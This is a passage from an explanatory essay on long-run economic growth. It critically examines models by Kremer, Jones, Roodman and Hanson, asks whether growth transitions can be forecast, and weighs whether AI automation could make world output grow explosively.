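If *λ* is one-third, which Kremer considers generous, technology that is 10 per cent better supports 33 per cent more people. In general, population grows 1/*λ* times as fast as technology. The other assumption is that each person contributes equally to invention, however many people there are, so that technology grows at a rate *kP*. Putting the two together gives

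$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{k}{\lambda}\,P$$

The growth rate is proportional to population, so *B* is 1 and the solution becomes infinite at a finite date. Neither assumption alone would produce this result. Technology would grow exponentially if the number of inventors were fixed, and population would grow exponentially if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population size.

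The second assumption also says that an idea raises technology by the same percentage in an advanced economy as in a primitive one. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, in which the yearly addition to technology is *k* times *P* to the power *ψ* times *A* to the power *φ*. A low *φ* means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The scale effect becomes

$$B = \psi - \lambda(1-\varphi)$$

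If *ψ* and *φ* are both 1, the
 result is the simple case. If *φ* is instead 0, so that each invention adds the same absolute amount, *B* is two-thirds when *λ* is one-third. When *λ* is 0.54, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for land in preindustrial England, *B* is 0.46, not far from Roodman's 0.55 for world output. The theory is therefore compatible with most of the fitted values of *B*, so the fits do little to test it.

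The obvious objection is that England industrialised before China and India, which had far more people. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders, even if slowly, so the relevant population is everyone in contact. Belgium is rich because it can use other people's inventions without making many of its own. He also allows for poor people being less likely to invent. Even then, an outside boost to population would reduce the total number of ideas only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income (again with *λ* at one-third).

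These are reasonable answers, but they make the theory hard to test by comparing countries. The Malthusian half is easier to check. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) used differences in land between countries and found that, before industrialization, better technology made populations larger but not much richer. To test whether more people produce more ideas, we need populations that could not copy one another's ideas.

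### Regions cut off by the sea

Rising seas at the end of the last ice age flooded land bridges around 10,000 BCE, though not all at the same time, and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. Kremer assumes that these regions all started with similar technology and with population in proportion to land area. The larger regions should then have progressed faster and had more people per square kilometre by 1500.

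| Region | Land, million square km | People per square km, about 1500 | People per square km in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer points out that if size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

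That calculation overstates the evidence for the theory because it treats every order as equally likely. A larger landmass also has more kinds of climate and more wild species. The Old World had wild wheat and barley, and the ancestors of sheep, cattle and horses. The Americas had maize but few large animals that people could tame, and Australia had very few species suited to farming. If the available species determined how far each region developed, the order would be the same even if the number of inventors had no effect, and five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

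Tasmania is a more useful case than the others because neither it nor mainland Australia had much to domesticate, yet Tasmanians had fewer tools than mainlanders. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. This suggests that small populations fall behind. But technology never declines in Kremer's simple equation, so the loss fits better with the model described earlier, in which isolated groups forget complex skills because learners copy imperfectly.

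The model matches the densities less well than the order. Tasmania's density may have been higher than Australia's, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts, and the model's figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of his estimate. Matching the Old World's density also requires a growth constant more than six times as large as the one from his regression on world population. With that constant, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4 per cent a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in about 1573. World population actually grew by about 0.25 per cent a year in the sixteenth century.

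Kremer calls his assumptions heroic, and changing them helps. If the population in 10,000 BCE was 10 million instead of 4 million, and sub-Saharan Africa is counted as a separate region, the density for the Americas rises to about 0.2. It is still fair to say the comparison supports a link between size and progress, but not any particular value of *B*.

### Climate, species and technology alone

Climate is a serious alternative explanation for the start of farming. People began to farm independently in the Old World and the Americas, in both cases after the ice age ended, although the two populations were probably very different in size. A warmer and steadier climate explains that coincidence better than the number of inventors does. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes the tens of thousands of years before farming as a time of very limited progress, as one would expect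 if the climate was holding people back. But Kremer's theory also predicts slow progress in that period, so this evidence does not favour either explanation. His regression estimate implies that a population of 4 million would at first grow by about 0.002 per cent a year and take about 24,000 years to double.

Neither climate nor wild species can explain why growth kept speeding up after farming had spread. The main alternative explanation is that existing tools help people make better ones, so progress speeds up regardless of the number of people. To match the history of population, *φ* would have to be about 4, which means that each doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. Kremer notes that technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate. There is no independent reason to think that *φ* was 4 for thousands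 of years and then fell.

### Population growth reaches its limit

The simple model assumes that population catches up with technology at once. In reality, there is a limit to how fast people can have children and keep them alive, so people get richer when technology improves too fast for population to keep up. When *λ* is one-third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person from rising. If technology improves by 0.1 per cent a year, population growth of 0.3 per cent is enough. If it improves by 1 per cent a year, population would have to grow by 3 per cent, which has never happened worldwide.

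As incomes rise, birth rates eventually fall. Economists have suggested that higher wages increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children, especially when women's wages rise, and that parents may prefer to educate two children well instead of raising six. The fall in death rates and then in birth rates that accompanies modern growth is called the demographic transition. In Kremer's fuller model, this transition results from the acceleration itself, without any famine or shortage of land. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, also builds a model in which living standards hardly change for thousands of years and then rise quickly.

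World population growth peaked in the 1960s, though the exact year and rate depend on the series. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* gives a peak of 2.3 per cent in 1963, while the World Bank figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World* reach 2.1 per cent in the same year. Growth is now about 0.9 per cent. According to UN figures that Roodman cites, the average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and half as many in the late 2010s.

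Global fertility fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations' latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Population was 8.2 billion in 2024, and the UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Most of the growth still to come is momentum from the past. Today's large generations of young people will account for 79 per cent of the increase up to 2054, even if they have small families.

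The peak may come sooner. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think world fertility is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces itself, which would be a first in human history. They forecast that population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper. The two forecast peaks are about 30 years apart, but both fall in this century.

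Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick also cast doubt on income as the cause of falling fertility. They find that fertility has lately fallen most outside the rich countries, and among women with little money or schooling. Of the 236 countries and territories in their data, 219 have a downward trend of their own, and none is levelling off. They conclude that none of the usual explanations fits, and tentatively attribute the decline to modern life in general, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If they are right, Kremer's model has the wrong cause for part of the decline, but the feedback still fails because extra output no longer leads to extra people.

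### Did the feedback break in the 1960s?

For thousands of years, higher output meant more food, which supported more people and eventually more inventors. Since about 1960, it has mostly made people richer instead. Machines multiplied what each worker could produce, but they did not replace the inventors that faster population growth would have added, so growth in world output stopped accelerating when population growth did.

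The timing fits the world totals well, but not the leading economies. Roodman calculates that income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Jones, in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, plots American income per person since the late nineteenth century on a logarithmic scale, and it stays close to a straight line, growing 2.0 per cent a year. Income per person in the richest large economy was therefore growing at a roughly steady rate long before 1960. World output kept accelerating partly because population did, and partly because other countries were industrialising.

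Slower population growth also isn't enough, in theory, to explain why the acceleration stopped. In the simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, which has risen from 3 billion in 1960 to more than 8 billion. Technology should now be improving about 2.7 times as fast as it did then, even though population growth has slowed. It plainly isn't in the leading economies, so something must have offset the effect of the extra people.

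### Ideas are getting harder to find

Growth may have stopped accelerating because each new idea takes more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measure both in a range of industries, products and firms. In their best-known case, sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that increase took about 45 years, each researcher's contribution to the growth rate shrank by about 6 per cent a year. They found research effort rising and research productivity falling wherever they looked.

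So steady growth does not mean that innovation has been equally easy throughout. A growing number of researchers has made up for the falling productivity of each. Jones's version of the theory shows what this implies in the long run. If *φ* is below 1 and population grows at a constant rate *n*, technology settles down to a growth rate of

$$\frac{\psi\,n}{1-\varphi}$$

The long-run growth rate now depends on how fast population grows, and no longer on its size. Kremer shows that the same parameters can cover both eras. With *φ* at 0.4, *ψ* at 1.2 and *λ* at one-third, *B* is 1 in a Malthusian economy, and technology grows by a steady 2 per cent a year in a modern economy whose population grows by 1 per cent a year. However, he chose the values of *φ* and *ψ* to match those two facts.

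The model implies that if population stops growing, technology eventually will too. The slowdown would be gradual. With these parameters and a constant population, growth would take about 80 years to fall from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent.

Population growth explains only a small part of recent American growth, however. Slides for a reading group on Jones (2025), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, put its share at about 20 per cent since 1950. Most of the rest came from changes that cannot continue forever: more years of schooling, a larger share of workers in research, and better use of people and capital. The abstract of *The Future of US Economic Growth*, by Fernald and Jones, attributes more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to rising education and research intensity alone.

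On this reading, American growth has been above its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly, though Jones does not say that it must slow soon. Many talented people in China and India, and many talented women in most countries, never had the chance to do research. Fernald and Jones think that emerging economies could keep the total number of researchers growing quickly for another few decades.

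Jones's explanation is weakest in accounting for why growth was so steady. Education, research and population growth changed at different speeds, so it takes a fair amount of luck for them to add up to nearly the same growth rate decade after decade. Jones can answer that he measured these changes rather than inventing them to fit the theory. That seems a good answer for the period since 1950, but a weaker one for the nineteenth century, when few people worked in organised research.

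### Is steady growth the exception?

Roodman thinks that acceleration is easy to explain and steady growth is puzzling. Economists have long used models in which growth settles to a constant rate, but they get this result by assuming that technology or the labour force grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. In a model where people can invest output in everything, including technology, growth is essentially never steady.

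He gives the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. In the next generation, the economy can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input grows from 2 to 6 and output grows from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the first generation.

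Growth can keep accelerating even if new ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's model, *φ* describes how the progress from a given amount of spending changes as technology advances. He adapts the method of Bloom and colleagues to American data for 1930 to 2015 and gets a *φ* of about −3, which means that each time technology doubles, a dollar of research buys only a sixteenth as much progress in percentage terms. But in his main example, *φ* would have to fall below −9 to prevent acceleration.

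The threshold is so low because better technology also makes the economy larger. In the example, capital, labour and skills each have an exponent of 0.3, and natural resources, which are fixed, have the remaining 0.1. If the first three all grow in proportion to output, then

$$Y = A\,Y^{0.9}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Y = A^{10}$$

Each doubling of technology eventually multiplies output, and with it the research budget, by about a thousand. This increase easily outweighs a sixteenfold fall in what each research dollar buys.

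However, this calculation assumes that population grows in proportion to output, which it no longer does. If population is fixed, only capital and skills grow with output. Output is then *A* to the power 2.5, and the result is very different.

| Each time technology doubles, with *φ* at −3 | Population grows with output | Population is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output eventually multiplies by | 1,024 | 5.7 |
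| Percentage progress per dollar multiplies by | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Growth rate of technology multiplies by | 64 | 0.35 |

With a fixed population, the threshold for *φ* is about −1.5 instead of −9, and an estimate of −3 is well below it. So Roodman is right that harder ideas do not prevent acceleration by themselves, but in his example they do once population no longer responds to output. A large population without harder ideas does not prevent acceleration either, as the simple model shows. Explaining why growth stopped accelerating therefore requires both harder ideas and a population that no longer responds to output. Machines that could do research might restore the link from output to the number of researchers, since people can build more of them as output grows.

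Roodman has another argument against treating steady growth as permanent. Jones's theory ties steady growth to population growth, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, and income per person kept growing at nearly the same pace. Roodman therefore thinks the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from the longer acceleration, or the start of a lasting slowdown. He points out that history's other slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation.

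This is a good reason to be unsure about the next century, but it is not evidence that growth will speed up again. A steady trend may continue even if economists struggle to explain it. If the number of researchers levels off and growth in the leading economies does not slow within a few decades, there will be good reason to doubt Jones's explanation. Research effort has kept rising, so this has not yet been tested.

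## What can be forecast from two or three past transitions?

Economists have not settled why growth sped up or why it stopped speeding up. Hanson tried to forecast the next transition without answering those questions, by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. His method uses two numbers from each past transition: how much faster the new mode grew than the old one, and how much output grew before another mode took over.

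### Hanson's next growth mode

Hanson measured each speed-up in growth by how many times the doubling time halved. In his preferred CES model, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years under hunting to 909 years under farming (7.9 halvings), then to 6.3 years under industry (7.2 halvings). For a third case, he used the growth of animal brains before humans. Over the past 550 million years, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million, which together imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years. The doubling time halved 7.3 times between that period and the hunting mode.

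If the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years halves another 7.2, 7.3 or 7.9 times, the next doubling time would be 2.3, 2.1 or 1.3 weeks, respectively. At 2.3 weeks, world output would grow about seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

His other model, a sum of four exponentials, is much less precise. It splits the industrial transition in two, so the doubling time halves 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 times across its transitions. Applying each of these figures to the model's current doubling time of 15 years gives a next doubling time of about 0.1, 0.05, 1 or 4 years. The two models fit the past almost equally well.

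To estimate the date of the next transition, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as some earlier mode had. The estimate depends on the model, the choice of earlier mode, and whether one counts doublings of world output or of the industrial term alone.

| Model and what doubles | If industry lasts as long as an earlier human mode | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
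|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, industrial term alone | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote in 2000. He explained the two CES dates by noting that industry had already brought more doublings than hunting or farming, although by his own definition industry had not yet fully arrived. The dates are sample values, and nobody should expect all of them to come true. But the other seven range from 2032 to 2162, so the method does very little to narrow down when the next transition would come.

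Anyone relying on annual statistics would have very little warning of such a transition. Hanson considered a case in which a growth mode with a 2.3-week doubling time first became noticeable in 2041, when it raised that year's growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value (from, say, 5 to 5.3 per cent a year). The year before, the effect would be under 0.4 per cent. Within six years of 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years.

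Hanson's forecast has changed over time. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) expected a new growth mode with a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he expected growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250 and output to double every week to every month. But speeding up the 15-year doubling time in the same article by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The 6.3-year figure gives roughly a week to a month, but output has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. The abstract of a later version of Hanson's paper is more cautious, saying that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days.

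### A prediction interval from three numbers

The close agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks makes the forecast look precise. A standard way to check is to treat the past halvings as random draws from one normal distribution and ask where the next draw should fall. With *n* past values, the 95 per cent prediction interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

Here *x̄* is their average, *s* is their standard deviation, and *t* is a multiplier that allows for estimating the spread from so few cases. The value of *t* is 4.3 for three cases and 12.7 for two. Hanson's three values average 7.47 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the next number of halvings should lie between 5.6 and 9.3.

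| Halvings used | 95 per cent interval for the next doubling time |
|---|---|
| CES model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | half a week to seven weeks |
| The same, if hunting's true doubling time was half as long: 8.3, 6.9, 7.2 | one day to five months |
| CES model without brains: 7.9, 7.2 | an hour and a half to seven years |
| Sum of exponentials: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | three hours to 480 years |

The forecast in the first row is still fairly tight, but it depends on the comparison with brain growth. Hanson concedes that brain growth is not directly comparable, because it isn't obviously growth in world product. Without that comparison, the interval stretches to seven years, which is slower than the 6.3 years the model gives for industry, so two transitions can't establish that the next mode would be faster.

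The second row shows a subtler weakness. Each doubling time in the middle of the sequence enters two of the halvings, once as the new mode and once as the old one. If hunters' output really doubled every 112,000 years, the first number goes up by one and the second goes down by one. The average doesn't move at all, because the middle terms cancel:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{3}\log_2\frac{34{,}000{,}000}{6.3} \approx 7.5$$

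The central forecast of about two weeks depends on the doubling time for brains, the doubling time for industry and the decision to count three steps between them. The data on hunters and early farmers affect only how regular the steps look, and the figure for hunters comes from two disputed population estimates.

We can also test the method on the last transition by supposing that a forecaster in 1700 had Hanson's plain-sum figures for brains, hunting and farming. The two earlier speed-ups would have implied a next doubling time of three to six years. The fastest growth over any quarter-century in Hanson's series would double output in 13 years. If farming had lasted as many doublings as hunting, 8.7 at 860 years each, the next mode would have begun in about 2780. Using the number of doublings for brains instead would have given a date of about 9000.

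The first date from Hanson's method was a thousand years too late. The error was only 1.2 doublings, though, compared with the 7.5 that farming lasted, and would be about 20 years at today's pace. This is a respectable result for the method, but it is a single trial and leaves out the brain-based date that Hanson also used.

### Which past events belong in the class?

Psychologists call this kind of forecast an outside view. It uses the statistics of a class of similar cases, while an inside view starts from the case at hand and imagines how it will unfold. Hanson quotes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's definition of the two views in *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post on his blog. He argues that nearly everyone who writes about a future singularity takes the inside view, and that people forget how quickly errors pile up when they reason about details.

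Taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out, works well for estimating the cost of a railway, because the costs of many finished railways can be looked up. Growth transitions are few, and forecasters disagree about which ones to include. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the resulting argument "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Robin Hanson put a future singularity in a class with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, all of which happened. Another commenter had put it in a class with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had an alleged success rate of zero. Both are outside views, and the statistics give no way to choose between them.

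In the comments on that post, Hanson replied that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that he had never based his case only on projecting from the last three jumps. This seems right, but it gives up much of the appeal of the outside view, because his case then depends on other arguments for the support that the three jumps cannot provide.

Even Hanson has changed which eras he counts. In IEEE Spectrum he counted perhaps five, the first of them the growth of the universe, and wrote that each transition had multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250. His blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* starts instead with the growth of genomes, which doubled every half billion years or so from about ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Brains then doubled every thirty million years, only about 17 times as fast. If the next transition resembled that one, output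 would double in about 11 months, several times slower than anything in the 2008 range.

Other writers have seen different turning points. Roodman reports that François Meyer, writing in 1947, listed four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 40 per cent as long as the one before. If the pattern had continued, a fifth upswing would have come between 2006 and 2021, but world output grew no faster in those years than it had in the third quarter of the twentieth century.

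A forecaster also has to choose whether to measure time in centuries or in doublings of output. The chance of a transition could be assumed to be the same in every century, or the same in every doubling, which makes sense if a new mode needs an economy of a certain size. The chance of another transition within a century is given below under each assumption, with farming and industry as the only two transitions so far. The calculation uses Hanson's 2008 counts of nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and assumes that output doubles every 15 years from now on.

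| | Record starts 10,000 years ago | Record starts 2 million years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance in every century | 2% | 0.01% |
| Equal chance in every doubling | 54% | 40% |

Both rows use the same two events, but the choice of clock changes the answer by a factor of 27 in one column and 4,000 in the other. Two events are far too few to show which clock is right.

### Accelerations that came to nothing

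Farming and industry are in the sample because they succeeded. To judge whether a new burst of growth is the start of a transition, one would also need data on bursts that looked promising and then faded. Hanson thinks such bursts are the norm. He writes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as they reach the limits set by its size. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he adds that one could imagine millions of feedback loops in which progress in one thing speeds up progress in another. For example, denser cities may produce more inventions, some of which make even denser cities possible. By his count, only about five such loops in history have led to a jump in overall growth.

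If so, even an impressive, fast-growing technology is weak evidence of a coming transition. IEEE Spectrum makes the same point with recent data. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and Hanson could not trace any short-term acceleration to a particular invention, despite enormous technical change.

There were larger false starts too, such as the golden ages of Song China and Holland. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter built a model that allows for such histories, in which population, technology and social organisation interact and an economy can switch to a new phase or collapse. Day and Walter calculate the chances of a switch from a given phase and of different sequences of phases. A forecast based only on completed switches leaves out the collapses.

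Selection also affects the size of the jumps. An increase in growth has to be large before anyone calls it a new mode, and smaller ones are treated as part of the surrounding era. For example, Hanson's plain sum model has two modest steps between farming and industry, of 3.9 and 1.9 halvings. His CES model merges them into one gradual transition of 7.2, close to the size of the other two jumps. The regularity that makes the forecast look precise therefore comes partly from how the model divides up history.

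The past transitions are not independent cases, because they all happened on one planet and each made the following one possible. Unlike the two human transitions, the next one would not begin in a Malthusian economy.

### Roodman's 2047 as an outside view

Roodman treats the whole series of gross world product as the reference class, rather than counting transitions, and asks how growth has usually changed as the economy got larger. He contrasts this with a reasonable inside view, in which population growth slows, poorer countries finish catching up, and world growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less. His model instead gives a median date of 2047 for an explosion of output.

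The predicted date of the explosion is fairly stable under changes to the ancient data. Raising or lowering all the figures in line with their uncertainty gives 2043 or 2050, and two versions that go back a million years give 2041 and 2060. The date is much less stable under changes to the recent data. The median is 2031 if the series stops in 2000 and 2047 if it runs to 2019, so the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019. The same model fitted to population, whose growth has clearly slowed, gives 2175.

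In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the same foundation, Davidson (2021) objects to relying on this forecast. Davidson argues that near-term forecasts should give more weight to the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies, because those data are newer and better, and that the long-run record should count for more only as the forecast reaches further ahead. Roodman's model predicts growth from the size of the economy and does not separately account for how fast it has grown recently.

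The growth equation shows how much this matters. The time for the growth rate to rise from *g* to *h* is

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{1}{g}-\frac{1}{h}\right)$$

Davidson calls growth above 30 per cent a year explosive, and reports that Roodman's model forecasts it for 2043, with an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065. With *B* at 0.55, the equation gives a date of about 2041 if growth starts at the 6.5 per cent that the fitted curve implies for 2019. The date is 2062 if growth starts at the 3.7 per cent that the world economy actually averaged after 2000, and 2104 if it starts at 2 per cent, the pace of the leading economies. The choice of today's growth rate therefore changes the date by more than sixty years, even if the equation still applies.

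Davidson questions this, arguing that the model makes sense only where more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880. He takes the slow growth since then as confirming the limits of such models, not as evidence against their account of earlier centuries. This defence is fair, but anyone who accepts it can no longer treat the 2047 forecast as a pure outside view, because whether the forecast applies now depends on a claim about causes.

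He is just as unwilling to assume that steady growth is permanent. Growth of 30 per cent would be far above anything yet observed, but so, at the time, were 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Someone who believes in separate growth modes would still have to explain why the jumps between them should stop now. These two replies are enough to answer the claim that explosive growth is impossible because it has never happened, but they don't establish when it would happen. By Davidson's figures, growth first passed 0.03 per cent in 5000 BCE, so the first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time for the third had shortened in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 per cent in the 1940s.

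Economists' forecasts are much narrower. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 per cent a year up to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1 per cent. He points out that the survey never asked about outcomes they considered less than 10 per cent likely, and that it showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century. The survey therefore gave them that century as their reference class.

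### How far should a doubtful model widen a forecast?

In his plainer account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman writes that the quick failure of the 1960 doomsday projection should make any forecaster humble. He doesn't ask readers to believe the 2047 projection, but he argues that an outside view can be useful without dominating other views, and that a forecast based only on present trends underestimates how unstable growth has been. Even slight belief in the model should therefore widen the range of outcomes one takes seriously.

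Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that output will grow by 2.5 per cent a year from 2019 to 2100, which would make it 7.4 times as large. They assign the other 5 per cent to an explosion that stops at some physical limit.

| Growth in output if there is an explosion | Median forecast for 2100 | Average forecast for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 7.4-fold | 57-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 7.4-fold | about 50,000-fold |
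| Infinite, as in the model | 7.4-fold | infinite |

Roodman is right that a small probability can matter a great deal, and a planner who looked only at the median would miss it. But the average depends almost wholly on where the explosion stops, which no historical series can show. The 5 per cent is this person's judgement of how far to trust the model, and it can't be derived from the model itself. The defence is a reason to take a large acceleration seriously, but estimating how likely one is requires other evidence.

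### Date, speed and cause

Past transitions best support a warning against assuming that growth will stay as it is, since growth rates have changed enormously at least once in well-documented times. Roodman writes that people hardly foresaw either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. For farming this is an inference, because there are no written records from the time, but it is a safe one. Hanson makes the related point that a correct forecast before either transition would have sounded as fantastic as his does now. This is a good reply to someone who rejects a forecast only because it sounds absurd, though most forecasts that sound absurd are wrong.

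The date and speed forecast from the pattern both depend on the model used, and the pattern doesn't identify a cause. Cold Takes, which takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously, concedes that there are no very strong reasons to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern. It treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess on the assumption that they do.

Hanson has since changed his expectations, and in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he writes that his default vision of the future is now an economic decline of several centuries, starting in about 40 years. He argues in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that falling fertility will soon make population peak and shrink, and that innovation will stop as the economy does. This argument is about what drives growth and doesn't contradict the doubling times he fitted in 2000, but he now considers it a better guide to the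 future than the pattern in those times, unless people build cheap human-level AI before the decline goes too deep.

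## Would advanced AI be a transition of the same kind?

The main argument that AI could start another transition depends on what caused the earlier acceleration. If machines could do people's work, including research, extra output could supply more workers and inventors, as it did until people began having fewer children as they grew richer.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses laptops to illustrate how a shortage of workers limits growth. Giving a billion good laptops to the people who would benefit most raises world output, but after ten billion, the next billion add little because nobody is left to use them. If AI could use a laptop as well as a person can, each new laptop would also add a worker. For growth to reach 30 per cent a year, Davidson thinks AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including advanced research, starting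 companies and running factories.

### The old equation with machines as workers

The formula given earlier for the scale effect covers this case too:

$$B = \psi - \lambda(1-\varphi)$$

Here *λ* is the share of production that depends on inputs that extra output can't buy. *ψ* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and a low *φ* means ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if *B* is above 0, which happens when *λ* is smaller than *ψ*/(1 − *φ*). *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts that ratio at about 0.32, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the United States.

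In a Malthusian economy, land was the input that more output could not increase. Now that input is mainly labour, which Erdil and Besiroglu count as 0.7 of production, far above 0.32. If AI did all the work, only land and other natural resources would still be limited in this way. If their share were 0.1, as in Roodman's example, and *ψ* were 1, *B* would be about 0.7, higher than the 0.55 that Roodman fitted to the past 12,000 years.

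This calculation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and growth would still accelerate if the ratio were 0.16 instead of 0.32. However, the ratio comes from human research on today's problems, and it could fall. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and point out that a better fisherman does not put more fish in the pond. They add that a person can learn only a small part of what is already known, a limit that AI might escape.

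Output could also grow very fast without any new ideas, if artificial workers were cheap enough. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work, and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. From 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computation a brain performs, they put *c* at about $15,000. Saving a fifth of output would then be enough, and many countries save that much.

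The result is fragile, though. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which they consider possible, *c* is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. They also leave out the cost of robots. A spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, and if every artificial worker needed one, the economy would have to save 83 per cent of output. They expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, falling to a tenth in about eight years, but robots may not get cheaper as quickly.

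### Tasks that only people can do

Economists mainly object that AI may do most tasks while the few it can't do still limit growth. Aghion and colleagues call this a "weak link" economy. Production needs both computers and power plants, for example, but computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly. As computing gets cheaper, it takes up a smaller share of spending, and growth depends more on whatever is still hard to improve. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, is visible in past data. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed American productivity growth.

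Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model to argue the other way. Suppose machines do some tasks at practically no cost, and everyone moves to the fraction *f* of tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones. When *σ* is below 1, the scarce inputs limit output.

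| Tasks left to people | Output multiplies by, if *σ* is 1/2 | Output multiplies by, if *σ* is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 32 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Automating half of all tasks, even at no cost, raises output only about three- or fourfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold back output. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that growth would start slowly, but emphasise how fast it would become as automation nears completion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether, and how soon, the last tasks can be automated.

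Speed matters as much as the final level. A hundredfold gain produces growth of 30 per cent a year only if it happens within about 18 years. Spread over 80 years, it adds about 6 per cent a year. Aghion and colleagues show that growth could stay steady forever while the economy approaches full automation. With *σ* at 1/2, if machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 4 per cent a year. For output to grow by 30 per cent a year, machines would have to take over about an eighth of the remaining tasks each year.

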